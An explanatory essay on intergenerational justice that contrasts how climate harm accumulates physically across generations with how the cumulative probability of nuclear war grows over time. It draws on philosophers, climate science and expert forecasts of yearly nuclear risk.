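# How nuclear risk and climate risk differ in when and how they harm future generations

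## The two dangers and the claim that they differ

Writers on duties to future generations (people not yet born, especially those whose lives will not overlap with ours) often discuss climate change and nuclear war together. In both cases, people alive today benefit from a practice whose worst harms may fall on others who had no say in it. Philosophers study such cases as questions of intergenerational justice.

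Burning coal, oil and gas gives people electricity, heat and transport immediately. It also releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere. Much of it stays in the air for centuries, so a tonne that a power station emitted in 1970 still adds to the warming that people born in 2020 live with, and will do so in 2120. Some of the damage has already happened, and young people who emit today will live to see part of what they cause, but most of the damage will affect people who come later.

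Nuclear deterrence means preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall 2007) sets out its defenders' case that it makes major war less likely. A state that provokes a nuclear strike on its cities can be certain that it will lose, so even reckless leaders grow cautious. Neither side has to match the other's arsenal, because a few surviving warheads do enough damage, and nuclear weapons cost less than soldiers. If the threat fails, the result could be a large nuclear war, which would kill many of the people then alive and leave ruined cities to everyone born afterwards. It might also cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the planet. Rendall labels the generation that suffers the war H. Generations A to G enjoyed the peace, H enjoyed it until the war, and the generations after H live with the damage.

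Deterrence can fail without anyone wanting a war. Leaders have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and the warning may be wrong. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, describes decades of human mistakes and technical failures, including near misses and lost bombs. NTI considers nuclear use as likely to result from a mistake, accident or false alarm as from a deliberate decision. Nobody can check this judgement against past cases, because no exchange between nuclear powers is on record.

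### Harm, risk and the passing of years

A harm is damage that someone suffers. A risk of harm is a chance of such damage, and people can run a risk for years without being harmed. In 1995 a false alarm led Russia to activate its "nuclear suitcases", the portable sets through which its leaders can order a launch. Nobody launched, so the alarm caused no destruction for later generations to inherit. But much of the carbon dioxide that power stations released that day is still in the air.

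The uncertainty about climate change is mostly about how bad the damage will be. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a further trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide would bring, or how well people in 2150 will cope with it. With nuclear weapons, it is also uncertain whether a war will happen at all.

A house beside a river, on land with a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, shows how risk builds up over time. That figure is the yearly risk. If a family lives there for thirty years, the chance of at least one flood is about 26 per cent, and over a century it is about 63 per cent. These larger figures are cumulative risks, and they have meaning only for a stated number of years.

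In the thirtieth year, the yearly risk of a flood is still 1 in 100, and if none has come, the cellar is as dry as on the day the family moved in. For people who buy the house then, the cumulative risk of a flood starts again from zero. Now suppose the cellar also has a slow leak and no drain. Each day adds a little water, so the level on any date depends on all the days before it, and the buyers inherit all the water that has collected.

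The yearly risk of nuclear war is the chance that one starts in a given year, if none has started before. The cumulative risk is the chance that at least one starts over a stated period. The risk to the house is easier to deal with, because its owners can dry out after a flood and carry on, and they can look up a long record of the river's level. No such record exists for nuclear war. Rendall says there is no way to tell whether the risk over the past half-century was forty per cent or only fifteen.

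### Stärk's three contrasts

Franziska Stärk, who works on nuclear ethics and arms control at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, compares nuclear deterrence with inaction on climate in *False Twins*, an article published in *Global Policy* in September 2025. She accepts that both wrong future generations by imposing potentially existential harm on them, but argues that earlier comparisons have overlooked important differences in how they do it.

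One difference is timing. Climate risks, on her account, build up and intensify from generation to generation. The longer states keep nuclear weapons, the greater the probability of war at some point, "without it necessarily becoming more probable at any particular point". She calls nuclear risks transient, meaning that the risk from a past choice ends once the period has passed without catastrophe. But if the risk stays high, the probability that some future generation will face the aftermath of a war keeps growing, even though the threat seems manageable on any given day.

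Stärk uses the word "cumulate" for both dangers, but in different senses. In the climate case, something physical builds up. In the nuclear case, the probability of war builds up, but only because a long period offers more occasions for war than a short one. *Temporal Disparities in Intergenerational Justice*, a conference abstract from June 2024 that draws the same three contrasts, puts this more plainly: the failure of deterrence "becomes more likely over extended periods compared to shorter ones". This compares lengths of time, so it does not imply that a person born in 2100 faces a higher yearly risk than a person born in 2000.

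Stärk also contrasts the incentives behind the two dangers, expecting the appeal of fossil fuels to wane but the perceived benefits of nuclear deterrence to last. In her policy recommendations, she attributes the persistence of nuclear weapons to ideology and status, and advises supporters of disarmament to look for ways to replace or weaken those attractions.

The last difference is in public awareness. Climate damage is becoming tangible, while the public thinks less and less about what nuclear weapons could do to later generations. Stärk's own summary of *False Twins*, posted on an internet forum, uses the milder phrase "stagnating salience". Either way, the gap in awareness is widening, and Stärk concludes that injustice to future people is especially hard to recognise and address in the nuclear case.

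She does not conclude that nuclear weapons deserve priority. When a forum reader asked whether her argument favoured one cause over the other, she replied that she did not find it helpful to set them in competition, though nuclear issues might have some catching up to do in popular culture.

The subject here is the claim about timing. The other two claims are relevant because a small yearly risk matters far more if states run it for five centuries than if they stop after fifty years. How long they continue depends partly on what they think they gain and partly on whether their citizens notice the risk.

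### Where the comparison came from

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, discussed both dangers in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), when few people outside science had heard of the greenhouse effect. He wrote about the ecological effects of a nuclear war and named the heating of the atmosphere by carbon dioxide, for instance from burning more coal, as another large disturbance that could end in a breakdown of natural systems. He saw both dangers as side effects, one of economic production and the other of military strategy. But he thought nuclear war would be "unique in its suddenness", and that nobody would have the chance to watch the damage build up before the catastrophe came.

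Schell also explained why the unborn need separate attention. He imagined a war that kills billions but leaves a few million survivors on a habitable planet, who might one day restore the population. Then he imagined a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other injury. It would shorten no one's life, but humanity would gradually die out. The loss of all future generations is therefore different from the deaths of the living, even if a war caused both at once.

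Schell's position on risk would make Stärk's contrast almost irrelevant. He granted that a nuclear war might well not end the human race. But he argued that the stake is infinite and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people have no right to gamble and should act as though they knew that using the weapons would end the species. On this reasoning, a single year of nuclear deterrence is as intolerable as a thousand, and how the risk adds up over time does not matter. But an infinite stake makes every difference in probability irrelevant, so it would give no reason to prefer a safe arsenal to an accident-prone one, a choice governments actually face.

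Schell was alarmed about the near future. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, places Schell's book among the popular manifestos of the 1980s that argued deterrence could not hold even in the short run. Academic philosophers took up the question of future generations in the same decade. Later writers cite Douglas Lackey's *Moral Principles and Nuclear Weapons* (1984) for the point that much of the harm from a large nuclear war would be damage to the future.

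In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) compared the two outcomes that divided Western opinion at the time, nuclear war and Soviet domination. A nuclear war could end the human race, and he thought it considerably more important that future generations exist than that they live free of Soviet rule, which was unlikely to last for ever. He therefore favoured policies that make war less likely, even if they make domination more likely, as long as the chance of domination does not rise by significantly more than the chance of war falls. He concluded that giving up American nuclear weapons and relying on non-nuclear defence would be better than the deterrence policy of his day, but left open whether a minimal arsenal might be better than either.

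McMahan's argument requires a significant cumulative probability of nuclear war in the near future, "say, within the next 30 years". He explained that if the probability under deterrence were very low, disarmament could not reduce it much, while the chance of Soviet domination could still rise a lot.

Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, started from the opposite assumption. He accepted the claim of nuclear optimists, the best known of whom is Kenneth Waltz, that nuclear weapons make war very unlikely, but argued that the people who benefit are those alive now. They and perhaps their grandchildren will probably die before any war comes, but war is nearly certain to happen eventually unless the yearly risk keeps falling or the world changes radically. Disarmament might therefore make people less safe now but benefit those born three hundred years later. One of his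 examples was Ukraine, which John Mearsheimer, another theorist of international politics, had urged to keep its nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Rendall wrote in 2007 that keeping them might have discouraged a Russian attack, but would have meant losing Kyiv later if war is a permanent feature of politics.

McMahan would have seen a low yearly risk as a reason to keep nuclear weapons, but Rendall argued that the low risk sets the interests of living people against those of their descendants. He compared keeping the weapons to driving large cars and running up budget deficits, and he thought this conflict of interests explained much of why people find it so hard to give up both fossil fuels and the bomb.

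The vocabulary for that resemblance came from climate ethics. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner described fossil fuels as a front-loaded good, meaning that the benefits come now and the harms come later, and he called leaving such problems to the next generation buck-passing. Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, applied Gardiner's model to nuclear weapons, with future generations as the largest group of victims. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, added a qualification that comes close to Stärk's first claim. The worst effects of global heating are some way off, but nuclear war "may arrive at any time", so the harms of deterrence come later only in expectation, and an unlucky generation could be harmed by its own weapons.

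Rendall still emphasized the similarities, writing that scholars and activists in the two fields face many of the same problems and have much to learn from one another. Stärk had at first taken a similar view. In an October 2022 essay, excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment, she and Ulrich Kühn likened nuclear weapons to fossil fuels, describing both as legacies of earlier generations that now stand in the way of justice and sustainability. The World Future Council's *The Climate-Nuclear Nexus* (2015) had already noted "significant differences between nuclear and climate risks" alongside the many similarities.

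By 2025 Stärk was warning against transferring methods between the climate and nuclear fields, using the law as her example. Campaigners have sued for climate protection by invoking the rights of future generations, and nuclear activists are eager to do the same. She finds the idea very interesting but urges caution because the injustice unfolds differently. Climate plaintiffs can point to damage that people can increasingly observe, whereas nuclear plaintiffs would have to speak for victims who, in her words, "seem remote and hypothetical", after eighty years without a nuclear war.

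## How climate harm builds up across generations

The damage climate plaintiffs can point to comes from more than a century of emissions. Carbon dioxide warms the planet roughly in proportion to the total amount people have emitted, so each generation inherits the warming that earlier generations caused and adds to it.

### Why warming follows the running total

Plants, soils and seawater absorb about 56 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emit each year, a share that has barely changed in six decades, according to *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021). This summarises the main scientific assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The rest stays in the air, so the surface warms for as long as people keep emitting.

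It is less obvious why warming should rise in a nearly straight line with the total. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, split the relationship into two factors:

warming per tonne emitted = (warming per tonne in the air) × (share of emitted tonnes still in the air)

As total carbon dioxide emissions rise, each further tonne in the air traps a little less heat, because the gas already blocks much of the heat radiation that it can block. But land and ocean also absorb a smaller share of emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air. In climate models these two changes roughly cancel, and warming per tonne emitted stays about the same.

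Allan and colleagues estimate 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, with at least a two-in-three chance that the true value is between 0.27 and 0.63°C. As a rough check, people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which would cause 1.08°C of warming at that rate. The IPCC's best estimate of the warming people had caused by the 2010s is 1.07°C. The match is partly luck, because methane and other gases have also warmed the planet, while particles of air pollution have cooled it by a similar amount.

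The same calculation shows how much warming a decade of emissions at the present rate adds. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts this year's total at 43.3 billion tonnes, with 38.2 billion from fossil sources and 5.1 billion from deforestation and other changes in land use. Ten years at that rate make 433 billion tonnes, and 0.433 × 0.45 gives about 0.19°C, with a likely range of 0.12 to 0.27°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* gives a higher rate of around 0.27°C per decade for 2016 to 2025, but that figure covers everything people do to the climate, including emitting methane and cleaning up air pollution, which removes some of the pollution's cooling effect. The 0.19°C is the part due to carbon dioxide, and people born in 2136 would still live with roughly all of it.

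A fall in yearly emissions only slows the build-up of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, but the remaining 38.2 billion tonnes will still add to what people emitted before. Allan and colleagues could detect no slowing in the growth of atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy.

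Because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, scientists can work out how much more people may emit before warming reaches a given level. For 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement, the Global Carbon Project estimates that 150 billion tonnes remain, less than four years of present emissions. Emissions now reduce how much later generations can emit within that limit.

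The straight line is an approximation, and Sanderson and colleagues tested it under more realistic conditions. Earlier experiments raised the concentration of carbon dioxide by one per cent a year, which implies emissions that climb far above today's. They instead ran each model with constant emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year (about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), which is close to the present rate. After a century the warming was about 0.1°C lower than the older method suggests. The differences between models were much larger. For the same emissions, the detailed ones warmed by 1.1 to 2.4°C. In some of them the land stopped increasing its uptake of carbon. So it is uncertain how much warming each tonne will bring later generations, but the warming accumulates in all the models.

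### What happens after net zero

Net zero is the state in which people add no more carbon dioxide to the air than they remove. After that point, the concentration of carbon dioxide would fall, because land and ocean would go on absorbing the gas with no net emissions to replace it. The air would then trap less heat, which would prevent the decades of further warming that many people expect. That warming would occur if the concentration stayed fixed, because the oceans would still be warming in response to the carbon dioxide already in the air.

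The ocean's slowing uptake of heat counteracts this cooling. The ocean has stored roughly 91 per cent of the extra heat that the Earth has retained since 1971, which has kept the surface cooler than it would otherwise be, but it takes up less heat as it warms. According to *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023), a review, the two effects roughly cancel out in models, and the IPCC's best estimate of the further change in temperature is zero.

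The estimate of zero further warming is uncertain. For a world that has warmed by about 2°C, the IPCC judged it likely that the temperature would change by less than 0.3°C in either direction in the half century after emissions stop. In the largest comparison, 18 models gave results from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming. Sanderson and colleagues found changes about 30 per cent smaller on average when emissions were near today's rate before they stopped. Little is known about later centuries because few detailed models have been run that far. In some that were, the temperature fell for a hundred years and then began to rise.

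If the best estimate is right, stopping emissions would stop the warming but not reverse it, so a person born two centuries after net zero would live in about the same heat as the people who achieved it.

### The sea level that past emissions have fixed

Sea level takes far longer to respond. Water expands as it warms, but heat needs centuries or millennia to spread through the deep ocean, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica adjust just as slowly. When the temperature levels off, most of the rise is still to come, even if nobody emits another tonne. This is committed harm, meaning damage that past actions have already made unavoidable.

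Allan and colleagues project that over the next 2,000 years the sea would rise by about 2 to 3 metres if warming stops at 1.5°C, 2 to 6 metres at 2°C, and 19 to 22 metres at 5°C, and would go on rising afterwards. They have low confidence in these numbers, but high confidence that seas will stay higher for thousands of years.

*The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* gives a simpler rule, in which each degree of warming raises sea level by about 0.6 metres after 100 years, 4 metres after 2,000 years and 7 metres after 10,000. The rule overestimates the rise at low warming. At 2°C it gives 8 metres after 2,000 years, which is above the top of the IPCC's range. It is more useful for showing the delay, since only about 15 per cent of the rise it predicts over 2,000 years happens in the first century, within the lifetimes of people who might have known the emitters.

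Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions* (2025), estimated how much successive decades of emissions add to sea-level rise. They took standard emissions scenarios, cut all greenhouse gas emissions to zero at different dates, and used a simplified climate and sea-level model to calculate sea level in 2300. The table gives their middle estimates, in metres above the 1995–2014 average.

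| Emissions continue until | Path resembling current policies | Strictest path |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2030 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2050 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2070 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 2090 | 1.08 | 0.44 |

On the current-policy path, emissions from 2020 to 2050 add about 0.3 metres to sea level, and emissions from 2050 to 2090 add another 0.5. The people responsible for much of the second amount are now children or not yet born. The ranges are wide, from 0.69 to 1.77 metres for the last figure in the middle column, because it is uncertain how ice sheets will behave. The calculation stops in 2300, long before the sea has finished responding, so these figures are much smaller than the IPCC's for 2,000 years.

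Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, they argue that even 1.2°C of lasting warming would probably raise the sea by several metres over the coming centuries, and that a safe level of warming is near 1°C or lower. They base this partly on the last warm period between ice ages, about 125,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation and the sea was probably several metres higher than today. The comparison is imperfect because changes in the Earth's orbit caused that warmth and heated the polar regions much more than the average, and because published estimates of the peak sea level range from about 1 to 9 metres above today's level. Even a rise at the low end of that range would matter a great deal, since around 230 million people live less than a metre above the sea.

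### From one cohort to the next

*Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes* (Grant, Vanderkelen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) estimates individual people's lifetime exposure to climate extremes, which global averages do not show. It covers everyone born between 1960 and 2020 in 177 countries. For each square of a global grid, the researchers used models of the pre-industrial climate to assemble tens of thousands of imaginary lifetimes and counted the extreme events in each. They then set a threshold that only one in ten thousand of these lifetimes would exceed. Anyone who exceeds it in the warming climate has what they call unprecedented lifetime exposure.

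The study counts six kinds of extreme event under 21 warming paths, which reach between 1.5 and 3.5°C in 2100. It defines a heatwave as three days of heat so severe that it would have occurred in that place once a century in the pre-industrial climate. In Brussels the threshold is six such heatwaves in a lifetime. A person born there in 1960 can expect three, while a person born in 2020 can expect about 11 on the 1.5°C path, 18 on the 2.5°C path and 26 on the 3.5°C path.

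Worldwide, about 16 per cent of people born in 1960 will have unprecedented exposure to heatwaves, whatever happens to emissions. For people born in 2020, the share is 52 per cent on a path to 1.5°C of warming and 92 per cent on a path to 3.5°C. At 3.5°C, 29 per cent of people born in 2020 would also face unprecedented exposure to crop failures, and 14 per cent to river floods. On the path to about 2.7°C that current policies point towards, the affected share at least doubles between people born in 1960 and those born in 2020 for all six extremes. Holding warming to 1.5°C rather than 2.7°C would spare 613 million people born between 2003 and 2020 from unprecedented exposure to heatwaves.

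Some of the increase comes from longer lives rather than climate change, because Grant and colleagues based the threshold on the life expectancy of people born in 1960, and later cohorts have more years in which to pass it. They also assume that a flood or wildfire affects everyone in its grid square, which can be about 50 kilometres across. But they leave out effects felt elsewhere, such as smoke from distant fires or higher food prices after a failed harvest. The heatwave results are the most reliable because they come directly from climate models, without a second model of rivers or crops.

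The youngest people in that study are already at school, but *Projected Exposure of Canadian Children to Rare, High‐Severity Heatwaves Under Continued Warming* covers children born in Canada in 2030, 2040 and 2050. In Vancouver, on a path to about 3°C of warming, a child born in 2030 would experience roughly one extreme heatwave by the age of 18, and a child born in 2050 roughly two. On a path above 7°C, the counts would be about 4 and 16, but current policies would lead to far less warming than that.

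### Does the harm keep intensifying?

Stärk's description of climate risks as building up and intensifying from generation to generation holds for heat only while emissions continue. Grant and colleagues found that on the 1.5°C path, the share of each birth cohort with unprecedented heat exposure levels off at about half among the most recent cohorts. If the temperature stays flat after net zero, someone born in 2150 faces about as many heatwaves as someone born in 2100. The total number of people who have lived in the hotter climate keeps growing, but the burden on each person does not. Sea level, however, keeps rising even at a steady temperature, so coastal towns will face higher seas in 2300 than in 2200.

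Later people may also be better able to cope. If average incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year, they will be about 4.4 times as high in a century as they are today. If climate damage then takes away a tenth of everyone's income, people will have less than they would have had without warming, but still about four times what people have now. Money also buys protection, such as air conditioning, so a heatwave in 2090 may kill fewer people than the same one would today. Grant and colleagues count exposure to extreme events rather than the resulting harm, and they acknowledge that they do not capture how people adapt.

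This is a good reason not to treat a doubling of exposure as a doubling of harm, but some harm remains. A sea wall is a cost of warming, since the money could have been spent on something else. Average income also does not show who is exposed. On the current-policy path, 95 per cent of the most deprived fifth of people born in 2020 will have unprecedented exposure to heatwaves, compared with 78 per cent of the least deprived fifth. The people who most need air conditioning are the least able to afford it, so growth would have to raise their incomes before the extremes arrive.

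The speed of sea-level rise also matters. The sea was rising by about 4.5 millimetres a year in 2023. The IPCC expects a rise of 10 to 20 millimetres a year to cause problems for defences that take decades to plan and build, and Stokes and colleagues warn that the rate could pass 10 millimetres a year as early as 2100 if the recent acceleration continues.

Later generations could in principle lower the temperature by taking more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in. Allan and colleagues conclude that removing a tonne would lower the concentration by about as much as emitting a tonne raises it, or up to 10 per cent less. Sanderson and colleagues simulated a full reversal, in which people emit for 150 years and then remove all of it over the next 150. In most models, the temperature at a given cumulative total of emissions differed between the two phases by about as much as expected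 from the small drift after net zero. However, the simplified models that researchers often use for policy questions tended to cool more readily than the detailed ones, so they may overstate how much removal would reverse the warming.

The larger obstacle to removing carbon dioxide is scale. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, cooling the planet by 0.1°C means removing about 220 billion tonnes, or five years of present emissions. New forests already absorb substantial amounts, but deforestation releases more. The Global Carbon Project estimates that newer methods, such as machines that filter the gas from the air, now offset less than 30 minutes of each year's fossil emissions, or about two million tonnes. At that pace, cooling the planet by 0.1°C would take over 100,000 years. The industry may grow enormously, but anyone who emits today on the assumption that others will remove the carbon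 later is relying on capacity that does not yet exist.

Lowering the temperature would not restore everything. Allan and colleagues expect that sea level would take several centuries to millennia to reverse course, even if large amounts of carbon dioxide were removed. *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* compares a world that never exceeds 1.5°C with one that peaks at 3°C and then cools back to 1.5°C. By 2500, the second world has lost 11 per cent more glacier mass. Some of its glaciers regrow, but a growing glacier holds back water that would otherwise run off. In half of the river basins in the study, this would leave people downstream with less meltwater for decades or centuries after the peak.

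### Tipping points

Most climate harm increases gradually as carbon dioxide accumulates, but some parts of the climate system have tipping points. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the system keeps changing on its own, even without further warming. Whether warming triggers this kind of harm depends partly on chance, because nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie.

Suppose that one section of an ice sheet will collapse once warming passes some threshold between 1 and 2°C, and that every level in that range is equally likely. A decade of emissions at the present rate adds 0.19°C of warming, which then has about a 19 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If warming stops below the threshold, another year at the same temperature adds no new chance of collapse, whereas each year of keeping nuclear weapons adds a new chance of war. With real ice sheets, how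 long the warming lasts also matters. Stokes and colleagues point to a long, mild warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the sea reached 6 to 13 metres above its present level. They also cite a finding that each decade spent above 1.5°C adds about 4 centimetres to sea level in 2300.

The IPCC treats abrupt climate changes as unlikely but possible, and more probable as the world warms. Allan and colleagues have medium confidence that the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north will not collapse abruptly before 2100. They cannot rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 under very high emissions, though they have low confidence in those figures.

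West Antarctica is the most pressing case. Much of its ice rests on rock below sea level, and in places the rock slopes downwards inland. When warm seawater melts the edge, the ice retreats to deeper ground, where it is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, which causes further retreat. In *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026) looked for warming thresholds in 18 basins, the areas that drain to different stretches of coast. They warmed a model of Antarctica very slowly and held it at each full degree until the ice stopped changing.

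In the simulations, some Antarctic basins shrank steadily, while others changed little at first and then lost most of their ice within a narrow range of temperature. With 1°C of warming, the basin that feeds the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers lost about 70 per cent of the ice that would raise sea level if lost, enough to raise the sea by 0.9 metres. Warming of 1 to 2°C would eventually cause West Antarctica as a whole to lose enough ice to raise the sea by about 2.1 metres. One basin in East Antarctica could add 1.2 metres at 2 to 3°C, and crossing the East Antarctic thresholds beyond 6°C would add more than 26 metres. Once West Antarctica has lost its ice, the climate would probably have to become at least a degree colder than before industrialisation for the ice sheet to regain its present size.

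These results come from a single ice model, and they give the final state of the ice but not the time it would take to get there, which could be centuries or longer. But the world has already warmed past the threshold that Winkelmann and colleagues found for Thwaites and Pine Island. Satellite measurements show that this region is losing more ice than any other part of Antarctica, and some glaciologists suspect that an unstoppable retreat has begun. Confirming this may take a long time because, as Stokes and colleagues point out, the first clear sign of crossing such a threshold may come only when the collapse is well under way.

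## How a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up

An ice sheet that has passed its tipping point keeps shrinking whatever people do afterwards. A year of nuclear danger that passes without war starts no similar process, but the longer the danger lasts, the greater the chance that war breaks out at some point.

### A constant yearly risk

Call the yearly risk p, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n years it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative risk is whatever remains:

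cumulative risk over n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent, the cumulative risk passes one half after 69 years and reaches 63 per cent after a century. Rendall thought 1 per cent a year a reasonable guess for the Cold War as a whole, with a higher risk during the Berlin and Cuban crises and probably a lower one by 1989. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the cumulative risk is only 9.5 per cent after a century and takes 693 years to pass one half. In the lecture *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026), a Harvard specialist on nuclear security, still warns that a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up over the long term.

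| Yearly risk | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% | 22% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |

The yearly risk stays the same throughout this table, as it does for the house beside the river. If 69 years pass without nuclear war at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the cumulative risk counted from then would take another 69 years to pass one half.

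The first nuclear war is less likely to start in a distant year than in a near one, because it can start in the hundredth year only if the 99 years before it passed without one. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of that is 37 per cent, so the chance that the first war starts in the hundredth year is about 0.37 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the coming year. Averages can also mislead, since an average of one war per decade would leave some decades with none and others with several (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*). Similarly, a risk of 1 per cent a year means one war per century on average, but more than a third of centuries would have none.

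The yearly chance of nuclear war determines which generations face most of the danger. A child born today who lives for 80 years has a 55 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and an 8 per cent chance if it is 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, people already alive have at least as much to fear as their descendants, but at 0.1 per cent, a war will probably not come until everyone now alive has died.

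### Is war inevitable?

Rendall (2022) claimed that nuclear war will come eventually if nothing changes, and defended the claim by comparing the danger with murder. In a city with ten murders a year, nobody can name next year's victims, but everyone can be confident that someone will commit a murder within a decade unless something changes drastically. This prediction holds even though people can choose not to commit murder.

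If the yearly chance of nuclear war, p, stays constant, the chance of avoiding war for n years is (1 − p)^n. However small p is, this shrinks towards zero as the years pass, so the cumulative risk of war approaches 100 per cent. The cumulative risk does not approach 100 per cent if states give up the weapons, or if the yearly risk falls fast enough.

If the yearly risk is 1 per cent and the nuclear powers abolish their arsenals after fifty years, the cumulative risk reaches 39 per cent and then stops growing. In practice it might still rise slowly, because disarmed states could build the weapons again. Rendall warns that nuclear states cannot reliably promise not to rearm during a conflict.

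The classic example of a falling risk comes from the American physicist Richard Garwin, and the political scientist Joseph Nye reported it in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). The yearly risk starts at 1 per cent, and governments cut it by a fifth every year. The yearly risks are then 1 per cent, 0.8 per cent, 0.64 per cent and so on, and even if the series runs for ever it adds up to 5 per cent:

0.01 + 0.008 + 0.0064 + … = 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05

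The cumulative risk for all time is about 4.9 per cent, slightly less than this sum, because a later year's risk counts only if the earlier years passed without nuclear war. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, built a formal model on the same assumption that the risk declines every year.

The chance that nuclear war never comes is the product of all the (1 − p) terms, one for each year, where p is that year's risk of war. If the yearly risks have a finite sum and no single year makes war certain, this product stays above zero. If the sum grows without limit, the product falls to zero and war is certain in the long run.

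Nuclear war can be inevitable even if the yearly risk keeps falling. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so war is mathematically certain to happen eventually. But the cumulative risk would take about a million trillion trillion years to reach one half, so this certainty has no practical importance.

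In practice, the speed of the fall matters more. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the total risk over all time is 9.5 per cent. If it falls by a twentieth each year, the total is 18 per cent, and if it falls by a hundredth, 63 per cent. It also matters whether some of the risk never goes away. If accidents and false alarms keep the yearly risk from falling below 0.1 per cent, Garwin's cuts end after about ten years. The cumulative risk then reaches 13 per cent after a century and keeps rising towards certainty.

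Nye concluded that if people keep reducing the risk, "failure is not inevitable in any meaningful time frame." Rendall replied that cutting it by a fifth every year is an optimistic aim even for liberals, who believe that trade, democracy and international institutions can make war rarer. Realists, who think that states will always compete for security because there is no authority above them, have no reason to expect a steady decline. Many realists defend nuclear weapons by arguing that disarmament is utopian. Rendall asked why people so pessimistic about disarmament should trust deterrence to work indefinitely.

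This is a strong reply to realists, but it has less force against someone who thinks that relations between states can change for good. That person still has to explain why the risk would fall quickly and why it would not level off above zero. Recent news makes this harder to argue. According to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* (June 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,187 warheads worldwide, slightly fewer than a year earlier. But SIPRI's director said that nuclear risks were rising, and the institute expects the number of warheads to start growing again.

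Nye also argued that the problem may disappear before a nuclear war happens. Over eight thousand years, he wrote, humanity may have other worries and will probably have colonies in space. For an even chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long, the yearly risk would have to average about 1 in 11,500. Rendall thinks the Cold War record gives little hope of a risk that low.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

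Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of specialists in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Between March and May 2024, they asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and, in a separate survey, 10 per cent among 401 members of the public.

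A 5 per cent risk over 21 years works out to a constant yearly risk of about 0.25 per cent, because 0.9975 to the power of 21 is roughly 0.95. At that rate, the cumulative risk over a century is about 22 per cent. The superforecasters' figure works out to about 0.05 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over a century.

These conversions assume that the risk stays the same for a hundred years, although nobody in the survey made a forecast beyond 2045. Many experts who gave high figures pointed to current tensions, which may ease or get worse. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would more than double the risk of catastrophe, and put the chance of an invasion by 2030 at 25 per cent. The survey also left out smaller nuclear wars, such as one that killed a million people, so if the experts are right about the large ones, the risk of any nuclear war must be higher than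 0.25 per cent a year.

The experts' answers also varied widely around the median, with the middle half falling between 1 and 18.5 per cent. If the yearly risk stays constant, that range implies a chance of about 5 to 62 per cent over a century.

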